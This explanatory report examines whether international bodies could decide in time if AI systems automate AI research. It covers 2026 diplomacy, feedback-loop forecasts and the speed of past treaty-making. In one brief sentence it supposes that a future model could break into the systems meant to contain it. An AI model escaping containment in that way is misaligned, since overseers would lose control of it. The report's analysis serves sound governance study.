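# Whether multilateral decisions can keep pace with automated AI research

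## What an international body would have to decide, and what exists today

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models and already use them to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If AI systems come to do most of this research, each generation could help build the next in months or even weeks. States usually act together through multilateral bodies, which several states set up under a treaty or charter to make decisions, and these bodies often need months or years to agree. Since September 2026, heads of government, scientists and the UN Secretary-General have called for some kind of international oversight of advanced AI. Whether overseers could act in time depends a good deal on which decisions they would have to make.

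### Training runs and automated research

A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In the first phase, the developer's software feeds the model a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over trillions of words. In a later phase of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the parameters to strengthen whatever tendencies led to good scores. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. The largest runs exceed 10^26 FLOP and use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The product is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so a government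 may be unable to undo a run after it has finished.

AI research is the work that leads up to such a run. Someone proposes a change to the training method or the data, writes the code, tests the idea on a small model, reads the results and decides what goes into the large run. Automating AI research means handing these steps to AI systems, a few at first and perhaps eventually nearly all. Successor training is a run, designed wholly or largely by AI systems, that produces a more capable model. Even then, a company owns the data centre and allows the run to start, so a regulator would still have someone to send an order to, but it would have much less time between runs that needed a decision.

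A company can get a stronger model by using more computation or by using the same computation more efficiently. The effective size of a training run is roughly its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A software change that reaches the same capability with half the FLOP therefore has the same effect as doubling the company's stock of chips.

Growth from more chips is slow and fairly easy to see, because it requires factories, power supplies and large buildings. Governments already restrict it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments would have no such physical growth to observe or restrict in a software feedback loop, where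 AI improves the software of AI research, the better software yields better AI, and the cycle repeats on chips the company already has. Forecasts of the loop's speed differ widely, partly because experiments use computation and partly because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

### Three kinds of decision

States could make a treaty, change a rule under an existing treaty, or approve or halt a particular training run. People who say international control of AI is too slow are often thinking of making a treaty, but the danger they describe usually calls for a decision about a particular training run.

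Making a treaty is the slowest of the three. It involves negotiation, signature and, in most countries, ratification by a parliament. But states need to do it only once and can begin before the problem arrives, so whether a treaty is ready in time depends mostly on when they start. Five years of negotiation would be fast enough if the software feedback loop were ten years away, but too slow if it were two years away.

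Changing a rule is different because the need recurs. Suppose a treaty sets a compute threshold, requiring approval for every run above a certain number of FLOP. As software improves, developers reach the same dangerous capability with less computation, and runs that the drafters meant to cover fall below the threshold. The members then have to lower it. Their decision delay is the time from the event that calls for a decision to the moment the decision takes effect. If that delay is D months and software efficiency doubles every T months, the new threshold will be too high by a factor of 2^(D/T) when it takes effect. For illustration, a delay of 24 months and a doubling time of 12 months give a factor of 4, which a cautious drafter could allow for with a safety margin. If AI systems cut the doubling time to three months, the factor is 256. A margin that large would bring many ordinary developers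 under the rule, and members would have good reason to resist it. They could instead agree on a schedule that lowers the threshold automatically, but they would have to guess T in advance.

An international body would have the least time when deciding whether to approve or halt a single training run. A run may last only a few weeks, or less for reinforcement learning on an existing model. A halt order that arrives after the run ends can still restrict how the company uses the model, but the parameters will already exist, and the company may already be using the model to develop its successor. A slow body would act too late if companies may train until someone objects, but would delay them if they need approval first.

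The three decisions can also take different amounts of time. A treaty that took five years to negotiate could create an inspector with authority to decide within a day, while two presidents can agree at a single summit to set up a dialogue that has no power to decide anything.

### What states have set up by the end of November 2026

Governments have come closest to proposing a body for such decisions in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement of 21 September published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre initiated the statement. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious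 incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last phrase describes a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts a procedure. A trigger would save time because nobody would have to argue about whether a meeting was necessary. But convening states only begins the decision process, and the signatories did not say who would measure the capability, what the states could decide once they met, or by what majority. The testing request also has a gap, because testing before deployment comes after training, and a company could use a new model internally for AI research without ever deploying it to the public.

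The first list of signatories includes the European Commission and 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and others can still sign. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reports that neither the United States nor China signed and that the signatories did not ask outright for a slowdown. The United Kingdom, France, India and Japan were also missing from the first list.

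On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security.

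In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards described the main result as an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military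 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI systems and does not cover how those systems are trained.

The bilateral channel between the US and China may still matter more than its thin content suggests. If the US and Chinese governments both ordered a halt, each under its own law, the orders would cover most of the training runs that anyone worries about. The channel could also help each government learn sooner of a serious incident in the other country.

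The United Nations' work on AI is broader, but it has no greater powers. On 23 November António Guterres, the Secretary-General, closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling on member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Its intended contents, listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. Mediafax reported in *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* that the organisers sought common principles that each state could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules.

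A day or two later the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), reported 47 abstentions based on a UN press release, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported 42, citing the Russian agency TASS. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Switzerland and Norway voted against. The draft supports the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence but take no decisions. It excludes military AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural.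 The full Assembly will take up the text in December. Adoption would change little for training runs, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call launched by French president Emmanuel Macron and promised shutdown mechanisms. Building such a mechanism does not in itself give any outside body the right to use it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

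None of these bodies, channels or declarations can stop a training run. The UN Security Council is a partial exception in theory, because the UN Charter lets it bind all member states once it finds a threat to international peace. But the United States and China can each veto such a measure, and they took opposite positions when the Council discussed AI in September. In practice, only the company conducting a run and the government of the country where it operates can stop it. Outside testers also depend on that government's consent. Until October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

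### Positions on a power to halt

The demand for an international halt comes mostly from outside government. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more limited request in a letter of 13 October. They want an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Such a body would write rules and collect reports, but it would not rule on individual runs. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, argued for international action when he joined the September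 statement, saying that the safeguards have to cross borders because the risks do.

Others prefer to rely on national or regional authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency. These authorities can act faster because they can issue an order without waiting for other states to vote, and they have courts to enforce it. But Mottley's switch would protect Barbados from a finished model without affecting its training abroad, and an American order to halt would not stop a Chinese training run. This second limit is a large part of why governments hesitate to stop their own companies.

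The US government rejects both a slowdown and international control. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration's reasons are competitive, and Bessent argues that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against attacks with Chinese models. Trump has left some room for "moderate regulations" agreed with Xi, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. At home the administration relies on a voluntary accord with the large AI companies.

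Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign their letter and regards the recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures. If he is right, better test environments would do more good than a power to halt training.

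China's government speaks much more warmly of international cooperation. At the Security Council in September its representative called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, and Fu Cong, its UN ambassador, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In Shenzhen Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026), which cited the Chinese state agency Xinhua. These statements put Beijing closer than Washington to the signatories of the September call, although China did not sign it. None of them includes an offer to let a foreign or international body stop a training run in China.

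## How fast a software feedback loop would call for decisions

At today's pace of research, a body that needs six months to stop a training run allows six months of progress in the meantime. If AI systems did the research and it went ten times as fast, the same delay would allow what now takes five years. Forecasters disagree about how likely such a speedup is, and much of their disagreement is about how much extra progress comes from extra research.

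### Why the loop accelerates or fades

In a software feedback loop, each improvement lets the same chips do more research, because an automated researcher then needs less computation or does better work with the same amount. But as the easy improvements run out, each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show when software progress speeds up and when it slows down. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last. The two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and then four researchers write the 4.5 papers for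 the third doubling in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to only eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Real software would reach physical limits first. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then 18), the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows.

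Eth and Davidson express this balance as a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. Because the previous doubling also doubled the supply of research labour, the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes 30 days, at r = 3 each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the last, so the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. At r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, and the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

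Even in the fading case, software would improve at an average of three times its ordinary pace for most of a year. The first five doublings take 300 days. They would ordinarily take 30 months, since Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. Eth and Davidson compare the 300 days with roughly one year of AI progress as a whole, because companies today also gain from adding chips. But this period would come when AI systems could already do all of AI research.

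The 30-day starting point is a guess about how much the extra labour from AI would speed up research. The chips that train a frontier model can then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably many millions. The first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so the effective workforce would be far smaller at first. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to remove that handicap soon. They suggest that the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two, but admit that this is speculation.

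### How much progress might fit into a year

Forecasters measure r for human researchers because the AI researchers do not exist yet. They compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For computer vision, the research institute Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields, which Eth and Davidson also report, run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

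Eth and Davidson adjust these figures. Epoch's estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, and largely leave out new capabilities. Each omission might mean that the true r is up to twice as high, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had a growing supply of chips, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a loop on a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values at which progress would accelerate and values at which it would fade. Eth and Davidson consider an accelerating loop "at least decently likely" if chips stay constant and nobody intervenes.

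How many years of AI progress would fit into one depends on more than r. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They set ranges for three uncertain quantities: how much research speeds up when AI systems take it over, the initial value of r, and how far the software could still improve before reaching physical limits. They then ran their model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Their overall guess was that the loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These are years of overall progress, including gains from new chips, so the software has to make up for those gains as well. The reliability of these percentages depends on the ranges they chose.

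In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. The group cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If companies fully automated research and r stayed at such values, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, Dong reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The group accepts that hardware shortages, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could prevent an explosion.

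### Chips, retraining and stubborn tasks

Automated AI researchers would need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million new automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

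Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. Automated researchers with plenty of time to think could choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before starting and stop a test as soon as the answer was clear. They could also work more on methods that need little computation, such as better instructions for a model or better tools around it.

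It is uncertain whether small experiments would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales of training and only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some ideas may help only on larger machines. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of ideas that work on it. One attempt to estimate how far extra labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. But the stock would probably keep growing, since the world's AI computing capacity now increases about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to lower r than to stop the loop at once, but nobody knows by how much.

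A second objection is that the most capable models take months to train, and each generation has to wait for the one before. Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving existing models without fully retraining them, and by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose software becomes 30 times as efficient trains its next model three times as fast and still has a tenfold gain left to make the model stronger. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

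If each generation of software made training three times as fast, a two-month run would shrink to 20 days and then to about a week. A body that ruled on individual runs and needed a month to decide could stop the first run, but the second and third would finish before it acted. Fixed compute thresholds would also become less effective.

The remaining objection is that AI systems do some tasks badly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and many observers think that the agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. If training had two stages with equal costs and AI researchers could improve only one, even making that stage free would cut the total cost by only half. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half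 the speed a chip allows can at most become twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which research accelerates until it reaches a part that AI cannot yet improve. A spurt could raise capabilities considerably and end before an international body made a decision. Early on, members would also struggle to tell it from a lasting acceleration.

One test supports the apple-picking view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an advanced version of the code and up to $10,000 each for computation and other costs, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. However, the models started after most of the easy gains had been made, and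 humans also needed roughly 16 hours of work at that stage for each 1% increase in speed.

The usual reply is that people would move to work that AI systems could not do, so the hard tasks would get more attention. The list of such tasks may also be shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers decide what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model chose better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing the next step is part of the "research taste" that sceptics often regard as the last human advantage.

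### What companies and economists measured in 2026

Companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write and edit entire files. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (Jeong, 2026) reports that AI had written more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only one part of research, so Anthropic's automation index is more informative, because it estimates how much research and development AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. The index stood at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check would be valuable.

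OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days. In a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

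Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is compatible with an index of 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The speed-up would be larger if AI also helped with the remaining tasks, and smaller if researchers had to wait for chips. By the same arithmetic, automating 80% of the work would make research five times as fast, and automating 95% would make it 20 times as fast. Most of the acceleration could therefore come late, as AI took over the last difficult tasks, and an international body that waited for clear evidence of a faster pace might have very little time left to act.

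Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the software feedback loop can already sustain itself without more staff or chips. They multiplied three effects: how much extra research improves software, how much better software raises a model's capabilities, and how much a more capable model adds to research. Acceleration sustains itself when the product is above one.

The first of these effects is essentially r, which they set at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort each seem to have tripled every year. They estimated the second from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For the product of the two effects to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example.

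The actual gain appears to be well below the required 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a Claude model, which is 9% a point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. A true gain of twofold would mean only about 4% a point.

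The result is sensitive to r, however. At r = 1.9, the top of the range Hinton's group cites, the requirement falls from 15% to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would just meet it. Two of the economists, in a research note for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. They expect the contribution of each extra point to grow as models improve. Their finding is therefore evidence against a self-sustaining loop today, but much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, or about what would follow complete automation.

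Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 were more cautious than Hinton's group. They estimated the chance that effective computation, which counts software efficiency as well as chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. They answered before most of the 2026 evidence was available.

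### Turning speed into delay

None of these estimates is firm enough to set a deadline for an international body, but they can show how much a delay in its decisions would matter under different assumptions. A convenient unit is the month of ordinary progress, meaning the AI progress made in one month before the feedback loop began.

Suppose that research is running at s times the ordinary pace when an event calls for a decision, and that the pace then doubles every T months. After t months the pace is s × 2^(t/T). Adding up the progress from the event until the decision takes effect, D months later, gives

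s × (T / ln 2) × (2^(D/T) − 1)

months of ordinary progress, where ln 2 is about 0.69. T is the doubling time of the pace itself. Software that doubles every six months, year after year, is improving at a constant pace and has no T at all.

If software research starts at three times the ordinary pace (s = 3) and its pace doubles every three months (T = 3), it makes about 3.4 months of ordinary progress during a one-month delay and about 39 months during a six-month delay. If the pace stayed at three times the ordinary rate, a six-month delay would allow 18 months of progress. These inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula. Three is the low end of the range Eth and Davidson suggest for the initial speed-up in software progress, and no study has established that the pace would double every three months.

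The table also includes a slower case, in which the pace starts at its ordinary level and rises tenfold over 18 months, as in the scenario from Hinton's group. In this case, s = 1 and T is about 5.4. All the table's figures are in months of ordinary progress.

| Decision delay | Constant threefold pace | Threefold pace, doubling every 3 months | Ordinary pace, rising tenfold in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
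| 1 week | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 month | 3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 9 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 6 months | 18 | 39 | 9 |
| 12 months | 36 | 195 | 28 |

If a body acts within a week or a month, acceleration hardly matters, and the progress made before it acts is roughly the delay multiplied by the current pace. Acceleration becomes important once the delay reaches T. In the second case, extending the delay from six months to twelve multiplies that progress by five. A body that takes a year would benefit from saving a few weeks, but would still be far too slow.

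The formula can also be used to calculate how long states would have to act if they limited the progress allowed between an alarm and a halt. Under the assumptions of the second case, they would have about 2.8 months if they allowed a year's worth of ordinary progress, and 27 days if they allowed three months' worth.

The formula's largest results are unreliable. With s = 3 and T = 3, it gives about 276 years of progress during a two-year delay, but software would approach its limits and experiments would run short of chips before progress went that far. Over shorter periods, the formula could underestimate progress because it keeps T constant, whereas in Eth and Davidson's model with r above 1, each doubling of the pace comes sooner than the last. The amount of danger in a month of progress also varies. Six months might bring only better chatbots, or one month might bring a model that can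 break into the systems meant to contain it.

### Slowing the research instead

Governments and companies might slow the research instead of making decisions faster. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter says the pace is a choice, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of gaining an "extra year or two". According to InfoCom, Hinton's group proposes limits on how fast capabilities may grow and wants somebody to monitor high-stakes experiments and be able to interrupt them. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies promise not to exceed a threshold, for example five times the recent pace of software progress, without specific precautions. These would include strong security against model theft and outside approval of the most important decisions.

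In the formula, the pace can be slower because the initial speed (s) is lower or because acceleration is slower (a longer T). Halving s halves the progress made during any delay, so a six-month delay allows about 19 months of progress instead of 39. Doubling T from three months to six reduces the 39 months only to 26. Over a twelve-month delay, however, doubling T helps more, cutting the progress from 195 months to 78, while halving s cuts it to 97. A body that cannot avoid being slow therefore gains more from limiting acceleration than from reducing the initial speed.

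An upper limit on the pace of research would be the most direct way to reduce how much progress occurs while a decision is delayed. If research started at three times the ordinary pace and could never exceed five times, a six-month delay would allow about 28 months of progress, measured at the ordinary pace, instead of 39 without the limit. A twelve-month delay would allow about 58 months instead of 195. If research stayed at the ordinary pace, the months of progress would equal the months of delay.

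An extra year or two before the loop begins would give states more time to negotiate a treaty and set up a procedure for quick decisions. It would not change s, T or D, so without such a procedure the body would face the same loop with the same delay a year or two later.

Somebody also has to notice that the pace is rising and make companies slow down, because a company that holds back alone may lose its lead. Better measurement would help, and Eth and Davidson want companies to disclose their software progress to trusted third parties. They also imagine society restricting research when it seems too fast and easing the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. But deciding on restrictions would also take time. If the pace doubled every three months and governments took six months to respond, research that was at three times the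 ordinary pace when they noticed the problem would be at twelve times the ordinary pace by the time the restrictions took effect.

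## How long multilateral decisions take, and why

How long a multilateral decision takes depends on the steps it has to pass through and how far governments disagree. Governments once condemned an invasion on the day it happened, but they have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a treaty. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, they brought a treaty into force in about six months, which diplomats at the time considered very quick. In six months, a fast software feedback loop might produce more than three years of ordinary AI progress.

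### The stages of a decision

States first have to put a new treaty on an agenda, usually by agreeing to open negotiations and deciding what they will cover. Each government's ministries then work out a position and send instructions to their diplomats, who have to check back before accepting anything outside those instructions. After bargaining, the states decide by vote or by consensus. Under consensus, any member can block the proposal by objecting. Each state then ratifies the treaty, which enters into force once enough states have done so, often after a further waiting period.

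Once a treaty exists, later decisions under it can skip some of these stages or pass through them faster.

| Stage | New treaty | Rule change under a treaty | Ruling on a single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | States agree to open negotiations | A member proposes a change, with fixed notice | A member or official calls a meeting |
| Instructions | Capitals form a position from scratch | Capitals review one proposal | Capitals reply within hours or days |
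| Bargaining | Scope, duties, powers and costs | A new number, date or standard | The facts and the wording of the order |
| Vote | Often by consensus | Often by a large majority | By majority, sometimes with vetoes |
| Ratification | Each state separately | None, or a deadline for objections | None |
| Entry into force | After enough ratifications | After a fixed waiting period | At once, or on a date in the order |

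Skipping ratification is the clearest way to save time. Every column still includes instructions and bargaining, so a government that dislikes a decision always has a chance to delay it.

### Making a treaty

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its parties decide by consensus. They set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2014, but at a review conference in December 2021 they could not agree to open treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others objected. The experts continued their work without a concrete goal, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

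By the next review conference, in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel did not (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

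After twelve years, the parties have still not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Any protocol they adopt would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it. The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, was adopted in November 2003 and took effect in November 2006. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted in late 2028 would take effect in late 2031.

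Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) moved faster on pandemics, at least at first. They decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. But they postponed an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and states cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The World Health Assembly of May 2026 ended without a finished annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Members now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. Even if they meet that date, the first signature will come almost five and a half years after the decision to negotiate, and sixty states must then ratify the agreement.

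The annex contains the hardest part of the bargain. Richer countries want samples and genetic data to reach laboratories quickly, but they resist making companies sign enforceable contracts in return. Developing countries fear handing over the data without guaranteed access to the resulting vaccines. Postponing this dispute let members announce an agreement in 2025 but did not bring it any closer to entering into force. Drafters of an AI treaty could make the same mistake by leaving the compute threshold, or inspectors' access to data centres, to an annex.

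The nuclear case went very differently. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded with a convention that obliges states to report such accidents. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), except those for the last two steps, which come from its *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

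| Step in 1986 | Date | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at Chernobyl | 26 April | – |
| IAEA board decides to have a text drafted | 21 May | 25 |
| Experts from 62 states begin work | 21 July | 61 |
| Experts agree on the text | 15 August | 25 |
| IAEA members adopt it | 26 September | 42 |
| Convention enters into force | 27 October | 31 |

The whole process took 184 days, and the experts wrote the convention and a companion treaty on emergency assistance in only 25 of them. They had earlier work to draw on. In June 1982, a group of experts had recommended that states prepare for accidents with effects across borders. Another group, with members from the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 to write guidelines, which appeared as the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Under these guidelines, states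 should report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention's definition is nearly the same. The work took more than four years, counted from the first recommendation.

The drafters also shortened the last stages. A state could accept the convention by signature alone if its own law allowed it, and the convention could enter into force 30 days after only three states had accepted it. Governments could also apply it provisionally before then. The United States, which had the most reactors, still needed the Senate's consent, so it was not yet bound when the convention entered into force. An AI treaty with the same low threshold could likewise enter into force without covering any large training runs.

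IAEA members also kept the convention's content modest, setting aside proposals to include nuclear weapons accidents and to require reports of smaller releases. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) quotes Hans Blix, the agency's director general, as saying, "This was the common denominator that was achievable today." The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. But a duty to report an accident is a much smaller burden on a government than a duty to stop one of its most valuable companies. The case is therefore good evidence that states could quickly agree to share news of AI incidents, but weaker evidence that they could quickly agree to a power to halt training.

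### Changing a rule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which they don't have to ratify. They must receive the proposal six months before the meeting. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, and it binds even those that voted against it.

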